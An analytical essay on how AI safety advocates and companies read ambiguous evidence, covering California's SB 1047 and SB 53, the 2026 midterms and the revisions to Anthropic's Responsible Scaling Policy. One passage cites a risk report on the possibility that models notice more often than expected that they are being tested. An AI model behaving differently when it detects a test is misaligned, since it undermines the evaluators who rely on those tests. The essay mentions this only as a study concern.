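If the people responsible for a project already read both sides, giving them more to read may not help much. A funder that doubts a campaign could pay for another evaluation, but the leaders who started it may judge the new evaluation the way they judged the last one. Thinking harder about the same material may not help either. Schultze and colleagues note that encouraging people to think through the details of a case did not reduce escalation in Simonson and Staw's study.

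Schultze and colleagues cite experiments in which people invested less after seeing unambiguous evidence that a project had failed. A funder may therefore learn more from one evaluation that would be hard to explain away than from several vague ones.

Another approach is to have people assess the evidence twice, once from their own point of view and once as someone who opposed the original decision would. This technique, called "consider the opposite", has reduced biased evaluation in other settings, but Schultze and colleagues said it still needed testing on failing projects.

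Organizations may not always look for bad news. The students had just learned of a loss and could read the reports for free. Hutmacher and colleagues report that people generally prefer information that agrees with them. An organization whose campaign seems to be going well may never commission the study that would show otherwise.

### How small differences grow

Rabin and Schrag published an early mathematical model of this kind of bias in 1999. People in the model sometimes misread evidence that contradicts their current belief, and if they do so often enough, they can become convinced of something false. *Updating Beliefs when Evidence is Open to Interpretation* (Fryer, Harms and Jackson, 2019) proposes a reason for the misreading. People in its model use their current belief to decide what an unclear signal means, then remember their interpretation and forget that the signal was unclear.

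Suppose one group gives a campaign a 60% chance of working and another gives it 40%. A clear result points the right way 70% of the time, so it has a likelihood ratio of 7/3 or 3/7. Three unclear results then arrive. They are equally likely whether or not the campaign works, so neither group should move. Instead, each group counts all three as clear results for its own side:

first group: 1.5 × (7/3)³ = 19.1, or about 95%

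second group: 0.67 × (3/7)³ = 0.05, or about 5%

If three clear results against the campaign follow, the first group will only return to 60%, where it started. If it had set the unclear results aside, the same three results would have brought it down to 11%.

Waiting for more evidence may not solve the problem. Suppose the campaign is failing, 40% of all results are unclear, and 30% of the clear results wrongly suggest that it is working. A group that leans towards the campaign counts all the unclear results as support, along with the misleading clear ones, which make up 18% of the total. It therefore counts 58% of results in the campaign's favour and tends to grow more confident. If only 20% of results were unclear, it would count 44% in favour and tend to discover its mistake. The tipping point is when about 29% of results are unclear.

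Nobody in this model wants the campaign to work. Interpreting an unclear signal can be sensible when someone has to act on it. If a legislator's aide promises to "take a look" at a bill, the group must decide whether to call again, and its view of how the campaign is going is a reasonable guide. The group makes its error at the end of the year, when it lists the aide as a supporter and treats the list as evidence that the campaign is going well.

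Fryer and colleagues also ran an experiment in which more than 600 people read summaries of real research on climate change and the death penalty. People with opposite starting views differed by about 0.8 standard deviations in how they interpreted the summaries. More than half moved further from the average view on at least one topic, though some would have done so by chance, and counting movement on either topic raises that number. Opinions became detectably more spread out on climate change (p = 0.04) but not on the death penalty (p = 0.45).

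### When both readings are reasonable

Doubting unwelcome evidence can be rational. Slate Star Codex's *Confirmation Bias As Misfire of Normal Bayesian Reasoning* (2020) gives the example of a friend in Berkeley who says a coyote walked past her house. Coyotes live in the nearby hills, so a listener believes her. If she says it was a polar bear, the listener assumes she is mistaken, lying or hallucinating.

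The same reasoning applies to an evaluation. Suppose an evaluator has a 50% chance of being reliable, in which case they are always right about whether a campaign works. Otherwise their verdict is a coin flip. They report that the campaign is failing. This report has a 75% chance if the campaign is failing and a 25% chance if it is working, so the likelihood ratio for the campaign is 1/3. A supporter and a critic who both reason correctly will update like this:

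| | Supporter | Critic |
|---|---|---|
| Campaign works, before the report | 80% | 20% |
| Campaign works, after the report | 57% | 8% |
| Evaluator is reliable, before the report | 50% | 50% |
| Evaluator is reliable, after the report | 29% | 62% |

The supporter now trusts the evaluator about half as much as the critic does, yet the report divided both people's odds by three. So the lopsided ratings in the death penalty experiment do not prove bias. The supporter would be wrong to decide that the evaluator is probably unreliable, throw out the report and stay at 80%.

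People can also reasonably disagree about what a result is evidence for. One group might believe AI companies only attack campaigns that threaten them, so it takes a hostile statement from a company as good news. Another might think the statement shows the campaign has lost its allies inside the company. If both update correctly, their views will move further apart. Hutmacher and colleagues add that this kind of defence is only as good as the way people formed their background beliefs.

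An observer could tell reasonable disagreement from bias by asking the first group in advance what it would conclude if the company said nothing. Suppose the group gives its campaign a 60% chance of working and thinks the company is equally likely to attack it or stay silent. If an attack would raise the group's estimate to 70%, silence must lower it to 50%, so a group that would raise its estimate in either case is not updating on the evidence.

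Another test is to have people judge a study's methods before they see its result. Hutmacher and colleagues describe a 2024 experiment by Celniker and Ditto that compared these blind ratings with ratings made by people who knew the result. Participants also reported separately what they believed about a policy and whether they supported it. Both their beliefs and their preferences contributed to biased ratings. The two are hard to separate completely, since people often support a policy because they think it works.

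A single case rarely shows whether a group is reading evidence with bias. Fryer and colleagues point out that no experiment can fully rule out rational updating, since people might hold some background belief that justifies their response. A pattern across many groups is more revealing. If groups that start at 60% confidence are right 60% of the time, and those that reach 95% are right 95% of the time, at most 63% of the groups should ever reach 95% (0.60 divided by 0.95). Suppose a funder supports 20 groups with different strategies, all starting at 60%, and 18 later report 95%. Either the groups were too modest at the start or some of them have been reading the evidence in their own favour.

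## Competing readings of AI safety campaigns since 2023

When an AI safety campaign ends without a clear win, supporters and critics often disagree about what it achieved. Supporters of a defeated bill may say that it taught legislators about the risks, while critics say it made enemies who will fight the next one. Either could be right, and supporters may have good evidence for their account. Settling the question requires an observation that is more likely under one account than the other.

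### The pause letter and the OpenAI board

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit led by Max Tegmark, published an open letter asking AI companies to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Thousands of people signed it, including Elon Musk and the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio. No leading company paused, and Musk announced a new AI company that July.

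Tegmark told the Guardian in September 2023 that the letter had had more impact than expected, and pointed to US Senate hearings and an AI safety summit the British government was organizing. Any attention the letter won from politicians may not have lasted. In the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *When Did Common Sense AI Policy Become Radical?* (2026), a member of Canada's AI strategy task force recalls that even Musk once wanted a pause, and reports that only four of the task force's thirty members focused on safety.

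The hearings and the summit are weak evidence that the letter worked, because OpenAI had released ChatGPT four months before it and GPT-4 about a week before it. Politicians would probably have taken more interest in AI that year anyway. It would help to know when British officials started planning the summit and whether they cited the letter. The letter asked for a public and verifiable pause, so anyone could check whether its demand was met, but it did not state what its organizers would conclude about their strategy if nobody paused.

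People in AI safety still argue about the lessons of Sam Altman's dismissal from OpenAI, although it was not a campaign. In November 2023 the board removed Altman as chief executive, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave, and Altman returned within days with a mostly new board. Two of the departing directors, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, later argued in The Economist that the episode showed AI companies cannot govern themselves and need outside regulation. Others, such as the investor Vinod Khosla, blamed the directors' ties to effective altruism.

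Both sides treat the episode as a test of safety oversight, so the board's reasons matter. A law firm that investigated for OpenAI reported in 2024 that concerns about product safety had not caused the dismissal, though OpenAI published only a summary. If the finding is correct, the episode shows that employees and investors can overrule a board, but not whether they would overrule one that was trying to stop a dangerous model.

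### SB 1047 and the law that followed

State Senator Scott Wiener's SB 1047 would have required the developers of the most expensive AI models to take precautions against catastrophes such as attacks with biological weapons. In *A Heated California Debate Offers Lessons for AI Safety Governance*, Kohler and Klaus (2024) report that supporters said the bill merely gave legal force to promises most developers had already made, while opponents called it alarmist and said it would devastate small developers who rely on openly released models. Anthropic supported the bill after amendments, but OpenAI, Google, Meta and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz opposed it.

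California's legislature passed SB 1047 by large majorities in August 2024, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on September 29. In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024), Newsom objected that the bill covered only the largest models and could give the public a false sense of security. He also promised that the state would still regulate AI and appointed a working group to advise on how.

Wiener then wrote a narrower bill, SB 53, to carry out the group's recommendations, and Newsom signed it exactly a year after the veto. An analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) shows how much the sponsors gave up:

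| | SB 1047 | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Safety plan | Must include reasonable measures to prevent critical harm | Must describe the company's own approach, with no set standard |
| Outside audits | Required | Not required |
| Releasing a model that poses an unreasonable risk | Banned | Not banned |
| New regulator | Board of Frontier Models | None |
| Maximum penalty | 10% of the cost of the computing power used for training, or 30% for repeat offences | $1 million |

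SB 53 also protects whistleblowers and requires companies to report serious safety incidents to the state.

### What each side said before SB 53

*Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*, released by Senator Scott Wiener's office on the day of the veto, carried statements from Wiener and the bill's three sponsoring groups. Wiener called the veto a setback but said the debate had "dramatically advanced" AI safety internationally. Nathan Calvin, of the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, said the bill had inspired a national movement. Soon afterwards, the blog Astral Codex Ten published an account based on anonymous supporters, who were pleased that they had earned some respect on the political left and found that most Californians agreed with them. In a poll that both sides had helped word, 62% supported the bill and 25% opposed it.

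After losing, Wiener had an obvious reason to look for consolation, but he also said he would work with Newsom's group on new legislation the following year, and he did.

Critics blamed the bill's sponsors for its defeat. *California's AI bill was an avoidable disaster*, published on an investor's blog, Air Street Press, accused safety groups of making radical proposals sound modest by saying they would affect only a tiny fraction of models. Kohler and Klaus, who were more sympathetic, thought the bill's first version drew unnecessary opposition because it included penalties for perjury and unfamiliar legal language that could have affected open models. Wiener had noticed the hostility before the defeat, and told Fortune (2024) in July, "I did not appreciate how toxic the division is".

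The Astral Codex Ten account, written by supporters of SB 1047, proposed a test of opponents' prediction that the bill would devastate the AI industry. If they were right, AI stocks should have risen when Newsom vetoed it. The day before the veto, a prediction market gave the bill a 33% chance of becoming law, so share prices should have recovered about a third of the expected damage. Shares in Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet and Microsoft rose by about 0.5% on average, no more than the Nasdaq index. This is decent evidence that investors did not expect much harm to large companies, but weaker evidence about the small developers that many opponents were worried about.

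Dean Ball, a policy analyst who opposed SB 1047, argued the day after the veto that the bill had tried to do too much and suggested splitting it up. In Hyperdimensional's *What Comes After SB 1047?*, Ball predicted that "something sensible would emerge" if safety advocates worked seriously on audits, whistleblower protections or transparency rules. Astral Codex Ten doubted this, arguing that the sponsors had already weakened SB 1047 and their opponents had ignored the concessions, so it was up to Ball to show that anyone would accept a slightly weaker bill.

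SB 53 mostly supports Ball's reading. Anthropic (2025) endorsed it and mentioned lessons from SB 1047. According to TechCrunch's *Scott Wiener on his fight to make Big Tech disclose AI’s dangers*, Ball called the new bill a "victory for reasonable voices", and a spokesperson for Meta, which had opposed SB 1047, described it as a step towards the balanced regulation the company wanted. But the bill was much weaker than SB 1047, and two industry groups still opposed it. The legislature also removed the audits, one of the three measures on which Ball had expected progress.

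Before the veto, Ball had complained on Hyperdimensional that SB 1047 would create a new regulator and enforce safety standards that did not yet exist. SB 53 does neither, so Ball's support for it was consistent with those complaints. Other opponents changed their complaints. Transformer's *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance*, published while SB 53 was before the legislature, reports that in 2024 they had warned about liability and, misleadingly, about developers going to jail, but a year later were worried about paperwork, trade secrets and a patchwork of state laws. The new objections may have been sincere, since SB 53 was a different bill, but sponsors can learn more from an opponent who says in advance what would be acceptable.

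### Did SB 1047 make SB 53 possible?

Newsom's veto of SB 1047 led to a working group, whose report gave him a reason to sign SB 53. Transformer notes that the report recommended much of what he had just vetoed, with the notable exception of legal liability. The group's leaders included Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford professor who had opposed SB 1047. Her role probably made the report harder for other opponents to dismiss.

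But this doesn't show that California needed SB 1047 to get SB 53. Critics can argue that the governor would have signed a disclosure law in 2024, so SB 1047's sponsors wasted a year. SB 53's passage is only weak evidence that SB 1047 helped. Suppose someone thinks the two accounts are equally likely, and that a narrower law had a 70% chance of passing in 2025 if SB 1047 helped and a 60% chance if it only caused a delay. The likelihood ratio is 1.17, so their confidence that SB 1047 helped should rise from 50% to 54%.

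It would be more useful to know what Newsom would have signed in 2024. Ball points out that Newsom signed 17 other AI bills that session, so he was not against regulating AI. Wiener complained that Newsom's office had not offered its criticisms in time to change the bill, which suggests the sponsors did not know what the office would accept. If Newsom's aides said they would have welcomed a transparency bill, that would be good evidence that SB 1047's sponsors asked for too much. If they said only the working group's report had made such a bill acceptable, the sponsors would have a much better case.

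New York can be compared with California, but the two cases aren't independent. New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act, another bill on the most powerful AI models, in June 2025 without first losing a fight like the one over California's SB 1047. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after negotiating changes that brought it closer to California's SB 53. New York therefore didn't need a failed bill of its own, but its legislators had watched SB 1047 fail and could copy SB 53, the law that followed.

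People also disagree about how valuable SB 53 is. Economic Security California Action's *Victory! Governor Signs SB 53, Demonstrating Government Action to Make AI Safe* (2025) describes it as the conclusion of a "multi-year campaign". Stanford Law School's *California’s “Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act” Gap Analysis* (2026) finds that the law aligns only partially or vaguely with the principles the analysis uses, because it makes companies disclose what they intend to do without checking that they can do it. SB 1047 would have scored higher on several of those principles. According to Transformer, disclosure might matter more than it seems to because courts could use the published safety policies to decide what counts as reasonable care.

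In their statements on the day of the veto, the sponsors did not say what kind of law would count as success, or by when. Astral Codex Ten predicted "the actual policy victory" for the next year or, failing that, one of the two years after. A law did pass the next year, but the prediction allowed for several more defeats and did not specify whether a law without audits would be a victory. Ball made a much more precise forecast about SB 53. While the bill was pending, he gave it about a 75% chance of becoming law by the end of September 2025, and Newsom signed it on September 29. That forecast did not test anyone's strategy, though, because it was only about whether the bill would become law.

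### Did SB 1047 provoke the industry?

Newsom said SB 1047 had "created its own weather system", according to *California's AI Act Vetoed*. Some of the companies that fought it later paid for a much larger political operation. In 2025, Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI supported a proposal in Congress to stop states from regulating AI for ten years. After the proposal failed, Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, backed Leading the Future, a network of super PACs, which are groups that can spend unlimited amounts on elections. Fortune (2025) reported that the network would spend $100 million supporting politicians friendly to AI.

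The order of events fits the idea that SB 1047 started this, but it also fits other explanations. State legislators introduced more than 1,200 AI bills in 2025, according to the CFR, a foreign policy think tank, so companies had many other bills to worry about. Andreessen Horowitz had helped to fund a similar network for the cryptocurrency industry in 2024 and may have repeated what had worked. And in December 2024 Martin Casado, the partner who had led the firm's fight against SB 1047, said he no longer wanted to drive the debate about regulation (Brice, 2024, *A16z’s Martin Casado says he doesn’t want to drive the AI regulation*). This would be odd if the firm was already planning a larger campaign because of the bill, though Casado may not have spoken for everyone there.

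If SB 1047 had provoked the industry by requiring too much, a more modest bill should have met less resistance. SB 53 partly did, since its opponents mostly made their case in private. But Leading the Future launched in August 2025, when SB 53 was already before the legislature, so moderation did not satisfy its donors. The best evidence would be the donors' messages from the time, which would show when they started planning and which laws they had in mind.

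In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposal to block state AI laws from a budget bill. Opponents of the proposal could see this as proof that a broad coalition can beat the AI industry. However, the margin overstates their strength, because senators had been negotiating a five-year version until shortly before the vote, and many joined the majority only after that deal collapsed.

The defeat also left open whether overriding state laws was unpopular or its backers had merely run out of time in 2025. Leicht, in *The Next Three Phases of AI Politics*, expected another attempt in early 2026, after an executive order on the subject, and in March the White House released a framework that again focused on overriding state laws. If the idea was unpopular, its backers should have found it harder to win support the second time, and if they had only lacked time, they should have come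 closer.

Safety advocates disagreed about how to use the victory. Leicht and Ball favoured a federal deal in which advocates would give up some state laws in return for national safety rules. Transformer's *A deal not worth making* replied that abandoning allies, such as groups concerned about children, would ruin advocates' reputation when they next needed a coalition. Transformer agreed with Leicht that other concerns about AI would probably drown out frontier safety in the coming years, but thought this made allies more necessary.

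### The author of the RAISE Act

Leading the Future chose Alex Bores, the New York Assembly member who wrote the RAISE Act, as one of its first targets when he ran for Congress. He seemed to welcome the attention. *a16z-backed super PAC is targeting Alex Bores* quotes him on what he does when the group threatens to spend millions against him for regulating AI: "I just basically forward that to my constituents".

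Bores lost the Democratic primary in June 2026. Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), summarizing an investigation by The Intercept, reports that the two main AI networks, Leading the Future and the pro-safety Public First, had spent $21.3 million for or against Bores. After the loss, Bores said the spending "really served to elevate the issue of AI", which is at least consistent with what Bores had said before it. But winning the seat was the more obvious goal, and other legislators may have concluded that writing an AI law is dangerous. Stan (2026), in *What AI companies want for their midterm millions*, describes punishing legislators who write such laws as one of the industry groups' aims.

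A single race with many candidates can't show whether AI money decided it. Axios's *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026) concluded in July that candidates were not clearly winning or losing on AI alone. The bills legislators sponsored in the following session would be better evidence. If Bores's defeat frightened them, fewer should have sponsored strict AI bills, especially among those who expected a difficult primary.

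### What the 2026 midterms add

Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026. Hashim (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, wrote that pro-safety super PACs had "won big" and that industry super PACs had failed. Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, reported that most Republicans backed by AI super PACs lost. Public First called the results a crushing blow to the industry's efforts against regulation.

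The election results are weaker evidence about the campaign groups than these descriptions suggest. Leading the Future entered only one competitive general election, in South Carolina, and the Democrats won there as part of a national landslide. Bot Mutiny reports that by late October only 5% of AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general election races, and that Leading the Future's network still had $34 million in cash. Industry-aligned groups also spent less than groups that wanted more regulation, $27.9 million against $44.4 million, according to *The AI factions* (Gage, 2026).

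Gage also reports that two groups campaigning against the industry opposed 11 candidates, and that all 11 lost. But if each candidate had a 90% chance of losing in such a year without the groups' opposition, and the races were independent, all 11 would still lose 31% of the time. A national swing makes that outcome more likely because it affects many races at once. To find out whether the groups made a difference, someone would have to compare the candidates they opposed with similar candidates they did not oppose.

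Analysts disagree about how much AI mattered to voters. In an exit poll that Gage cites, 56% called AI and data centers a crucial or major factor in their vote. The Information's *Six Ways the Blue Wave Could Shake Up AI, Crypto and Tech* partly credits anxiety about AI for the Democrats' success, but Hashim thinks AI decided few votes outside some local races and ballot measures. The poll is consistent with either view, because someone who was always going to vote for a Democrat can sincerely call AI a major factor.

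The election supports the SB 1047 sponsors' belief that the public was on their side. It also counts against the argument that being tough on technology companies had cost Democrats voters, since that stance evidently didn't stop them from winning by a landslide. In *AIPolitics 18*, Saunders attributes this argument to a project of the Chamber of Progress, which opposed SB 53. If Hashim is right that members of Congress are now less afraid of industry money, any opposition that SB 1047 provoked has done less lasting damage than the bill's critics might have expected.

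None of this shows whether a narrower bill would have passed in 2024, whether SB 1047 led to Leading the Future, or whether SB 53 makes a catastrophe less likely. The results also aren't evidence about the pause letter or the OpenAI board.

They are also ambiguous about the coalition that safety advocates have joined. After the veto, Ball warned advocates against allying with people who simply dislike AI, though he admitted that "it could even work". It may have worked as a way to win elections, but voters were often angry about something else. Chow (2026), in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, emphasizes opposition to data centers, and Gage reports that 40 of 41 local ballot measures on them went against the industry. A law that limits data centers might slow AI development, but it would not require anyone to test a model for dangerous abilities.

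A forecast by Hashim could help settle this. He suspects that Congress will pass a bill with tough safety standards and mandatory testing of the most powerful models in the first few months of 2027. If Congress passes only limits on data centers, that would suggest the election did more for safety advocates' allies than for frontier safety.

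## Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and other lab commitments

An AI company that makes an if-then commitment says in advance which findings about a model will make it take extra precautions, whereas the sponsors of SB 1047 never said what result would make them change their strategy. Anthropic published the first policy built on such commitments, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. In February 2026 it dropped the policy's best-known promise, to pause if it could not make its models safe enough. Anthropic said it had learned from experience, but many people who had relied on the promise thought the company had given in to competition.

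### The original promise

The policy grouped safeguards into AI Safety Levels, or ASLs. ASL-2 covered the models of the time, and ASL-3 set stricter safeguards for models that could, for example, help someone with modest resources make a biological weapon. If a model reached the next threshold before the matching safeguards were ready, Anthropic would pause. The company left ASL-4 and above mostly undefined, expecting to define them later. As late as May 2025, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) described the policy as a "public commitment" not to train or release models that could do catastrophic damage until the company had measures in place to keep the risk acceptable.

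When Anthropic (2026) announced version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, it explained how the original was meant to work. The policy would push Anthropic's own staff to finish safeguards on time, and other companies would copy it. When a model reached a threshold, people would see that the danger was real, and governments would then help with precautions that no company could manage alone.

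Holden Karnofsky, who later led the policy's rewrite, helped develop the idea in 2023 with METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. He has since written that a voluntary pause was never one of the main goals. He hoped that companies would work hard to avoid the embarrassment of missing their published standards, and that regulators would later require whatever companies had shown to be feasible.

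The promise also had exceptions. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund published by the research organization GovAI, traces how they grew. The 2023 version let Anthropic loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as when a reckless developer was about to cause a global catastrophe. The October 2024 version said Anthropic might lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to pass a threshold without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic would then have to admit how serious the overall risk was and press the US government to act. Anthropic could also revise the policy itself.

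In its public log of revisions, Anthropic (2026) describes its review of the first year. It found, for example, that it had finished one round of tests three days after a three-month deadline and that some tests had lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities. Anthropic concluded that it needed to track compliance better and make its rules more flexible, and the new version allowed six months between tests. The extra time may well have produced better tests, but an outsider who saw Anthropic miss a deadline and then double it could not tell whether it had learned how long good testing takes or had just made the rule easier to keep.

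### What the policy achieved in May 2025

In May 2025 Anthropic activated the ASL-3 safeguards because it could no longer make a good case that its models would not help novices produce chemical or biological weapons. It used classifiers, AI systems that check users' requests and the model's answers, to block dangerous material.

Karnofsky believes Anthropic would not have made its models so hard to misuse without something like the policy. The work needed help from people across the company who had other priorities and their own opinions about what was dangerous. Because the company's leaders had publicly committed to the goal, anyone who got in its way had to explain why. He is unsure whether the result was worth the effort, since the same people could have worked on other risks.

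The security half of ASL-3 went less smoothly. Staff disagreed about whether it should prevent even technical employees with authorized access from stealing a model's weights, the learned numbers that make it work. Karnofsky thinks preventing this was unrealistic in the time available. Version 2.2 settled the matter by excluding sophisticated insiders from the threats that ASL-3 security had to withstand. It took effect on May 14, the same month the commitment came due. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz complains that Anthropic changed some requirements when they became inconvenient. This looks like an example, although the commitment did also change what the company built.

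### When tests show neither low nor high risk

Anthropic had expected its thresholds to be clearer than they were, and it calls the result a "zone of ambiguity". Its models now pass most of the biology tests it can run quickly, so it can't argue convincingly that the risk is low. But the tests don't show that the risk is high either, because a model can know a lot of biology without being much help in a laboratory.

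Suppose evaluators think there is a 30% chance that a new model could seriously help a novice make a weapon. A model with that ability would pass the quick tests 95% of the time, and a model with only textbook knowledge would pass 70% of the time. Passing has a likelihood ratio of 1.36, so it raises the estimate to 37%. This is much too high for the company to call the model safe, but a government deciding whether to slow down a whole industry would notice that the model is still probably harmless.

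Anthropic also supported a long laboratory trial, but said the results were ambiguous and that more powerful models had appeared by the time such studies finished. Neither Anthropic nor Karnofsky, who mentioned a randomized trial with results still to come, named the study. It may be *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, which Hong and colleagues published the same month. The paper found that help from AI models made no significant difference to whether 153 novices in a real laboratory completed a core set of tasks. The date and design fit, but they don't prove it is the same trial. Either way, the result illustrates the problem, because a trial can miss a modest effect and Anthropic had released stronger models since mid-2025.

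A company may therefore lose the ability to show that its models are safe long before anyone can show that they are dangerous. The old policy required costly safeguards as soon as the company could no longer show safety. Karnofsky had hoped that governments would be ready to act at about the same time. He now thinks it was a mistake to imagine that a single threshold could mark both when the company needed safeguards and when governments would be ready to act.

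### What version 3.0 changed

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) took effect on February 24, 2026. These were the main changes:

| | Version 2.2 | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| If safeguards are not ready in time | Pause, subject to the escape clause | No promise to pause |
| ASL-3 safeguards | Required | Required, whatever competitors do |
| Protecting weights from state-backed thieves | Required for more capable models | Recommended for the whole industry |
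| Goals for future safety work | Whatever would make the risk acceptable | Published goals that Anthropic thinks it can reach |
| Reports on risk | Mostly about particular models and safeguards | An overall assessment every three to six months |

The published goals, which form a Frontier Safety Roadmap, are not binding, but Anthropic promises to grade its progress on them in public. One goal was to launch a set of ambitious security research projects. Anthropic had done this by April and replaced the goal with more detailed ones. Another was to build an internal system that could find ways around Anthropic's biological and chemical weapons classifiers at least as well as all the outsiders in its bug bounty programme combined. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records that the company had only moderate confidence in reaching this goal by January 2027, and reached it in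 October 2026. The second goal included a test that Anthropic could fail, while launching projects is much easier. In both cases, Anthropic chooses the goals and grades its own progress.

The new Risk Reports cover some models that Anthropic uses internally but has not released, and explain why it decided to go ahead. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) lists ways its assessment could be wrong, such as models noticing more often than Anthropic believes that they are being tested. Version 3.0 of the policy required outside review of a report only if it concerned an extremely capable model and Anthropic had heavily redacted the public version. Anthropic has also sought some reviews that it did not require.

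Anthropic has kept revising the policy. Version 3.1, in April, clarified that the company could still pause if it saw fit. Later that month, version 3.2 let the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose Anthropic's board, request an outside review and approve the reviewers. Version 3.3, in May, redefined the threshold for new kinds of chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on July 8, still had the same main parts as version 3.0.

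### Karnofsky's account of the pressure

Karnofsky published a long defence of version 3.0 on the day Anthropic released it. He said he had pushed for the change for about a year because the old policy was doing harm, and that he was not reluctantly accepting a loss.

One harm was to the company's judgment. Anthropic's leaders thought there was a reasonable chance that its models would pass the higher thresholds within two years. The company would then need to protect its model weights from state-backed thieves, and Karnofsky saw no way to do this in time without something close to a pause, perhaps for years. He therefore felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to conclude that models lacked the relevant capabilities, or that the safeguards were on track. He does not think this pressure led Anthropic to make any unreasonable decisions.

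Experiments on motivated reading mostly use students with little at stake. Karnofsky describes the same tendency among people whose findings could stop their employer from developing its main product. The pressure he reports came from the consequences of a finding, so it could affect someone who felt no need to defend the original policy. The tests were also ambiguous, which made it easier for people to interpret the results the way they wanted.

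Two weeks before version 3.0 of the policy, Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 could not fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher. Anthropic admitted that this capability was becoming difficult to rule out with confidence, and that doing so depended on more subjective assessments than it would like. The admission doesn't show that the finding was wrong. The opposite finding would have required a written case about the risks of misalignment, which is much less burdensome than a pause, and Anthropic published a report on the model's risks anyway.

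Karnofsky says the policy was also harder to change because people treated it as a "sacred cow" and saw any loosening as dishonourable, although he had seen the 2023 version as a first attempt. He wanted them to ask whether a change was good, and thought they had become afraid to admit mistakes. Staff working on the higher levels either tried long shots that would probably waste their time or made small improvements and hoped the thresholds were far away. Karnofsky thinks a public goal motivates people best when it is ambitious but within reach, just as a runner may do better aiming for a personal best than for a world record.

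Karnofsky's testimony deserves some weight because it is partly against Anthropic's interest, since the company presumably doesn't want people to think its past safety findings had been under pressure. But he works there, is married to its president, Daniela Amodei, and was arguing for a change that the pressure helps to justify. Others at Anthropic may have felt the pressure less.

Even if Karnofsky is right, his solution is not the only one. If people are reluctant to report danger because a report would trigger a pause, a company can remove the pause or let someone else decide whether the danger exists. Karnofsky wanted more outside review but thought that requiring it widely would be risky, because a reviewer could make unfair public claims based on private information that Anthropic could not discuss. He also found it hard to identify reviewers without conflicts of interest, since many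 Anthropic employees have friends in AI safety organizations and might donate to them.

### The promise people heard

Critics of version 3.0 mostly did not want Anthropic to pause just because it had once said it would. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, called the old policy "obviously unworkable" and agreed that Anthropic should abandon it, but he thought a company that breaks a promise should be held accountable for having made it. Mowshowitz thanked Anthropic for announcing the change early instead of waiting until it wanted to break the rule.

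They complained that people had made decisions based on the promise. Habryka says Anthropic employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company in advance. In an earlier online exchange, someone had objected that the policy was unclear about when Anthropic would pause. Evan Hubinger, a senior researcher at Anthropic, replied that the conditions were "very clear" and suggested that the critic had not read the policy. Hubinger now says he meant only that the conditions were clear, not that Anthropic would never change them.

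Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, an AI governance researcher, argued that Anthropic and its staff had used the promise to dismiss critics and recruit people worried about safety. He also thought they had used it to argue for voluntary commitments when governments were more willing to consider strict regulation. If so, the promise may have taken the place of a law that the company could not have revised, a harm that Anthropic's review of its theory of change left out.

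Drake Thomas, an Anthropic employee who supports version 3.0, conceded part of this. He said that the text of the first version and many employees' statements had made the commitments sound much firmer than they were. He called this poor judgment and said he shared the blame. But he thought the aim had been to make regulation more likely by showing that if-then rules worked, and he considered it fortunate that precise thresholds were not yet law when they turned out to work badly.

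Thomas also said that many staff could see early discussion of something like version 3.0 by January 2025. People outside the company could go on relying on the old promise for another year. Someone who joined Anthropic in the autumn of 2025 because of that promise might have wanted to know that the company was thinking of dropping it. Even if Anthropic was right to change the policy, it could have told outsiders sooner that it had doubts.

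Anthropic had caused similar disappointment before. Ruben Bloom, who also works on LessWrong, recalls Anthropic employees telling him in 2022 to worry less because the company would not push the frontier of AI capabilities, and later pointing to the Responsible Scaling Policy instead. Mowshowitz concluded that people should read Anthropic's remaining commitments as statements of intent. Someone who discounts them this way is learning from the company's record, and Anthropic will now find it harder to gain trust with a promise it intends to keep.

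### The case for binding oneself

A company may know that it will one day want to release a model whose safety is uncertain, and that its money and prestige will then depend on the answer. It can guard against motivated reasoning by setting the rule for that decision beforehand. Karnofsky accepted that this concern was fair, but answered that a rule written years ahead may require the wrong thing.

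Suppose 100 models have ambiguous test results, and 20 of them are dangerous. A fixed rule delays all 100, so it wrongly holds back 80. A company that judges each case fairly releases five of the dangerous models and wrongly delays ten harmless ones. A biased company releases 15 of the dangerous ones and wrongly delays two. If each dangerous release does 10 units of harm, the mistakes cost this much in total:

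| | Each needless delay costs 1 | Each needless delay costs 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed rule | 80 | 160 |
| Fair judgment | 60 | 70 |
| Biased judgment | 152 | 154 |

Fair judgment is best whether delays do little harm or a lot. But if the company will be biased, a fixed rule is far better than its judgment when delays do little harm, and slightly worse when they do a lot. Anthropic's defenders think delays do a lot of harm, partly because less careful rivals would move ahead. Its critics are more worried about bias. Showing that the rule would sometimes have required a pointless pause doesn't settle the disagreement, because a useful rule might do that too.

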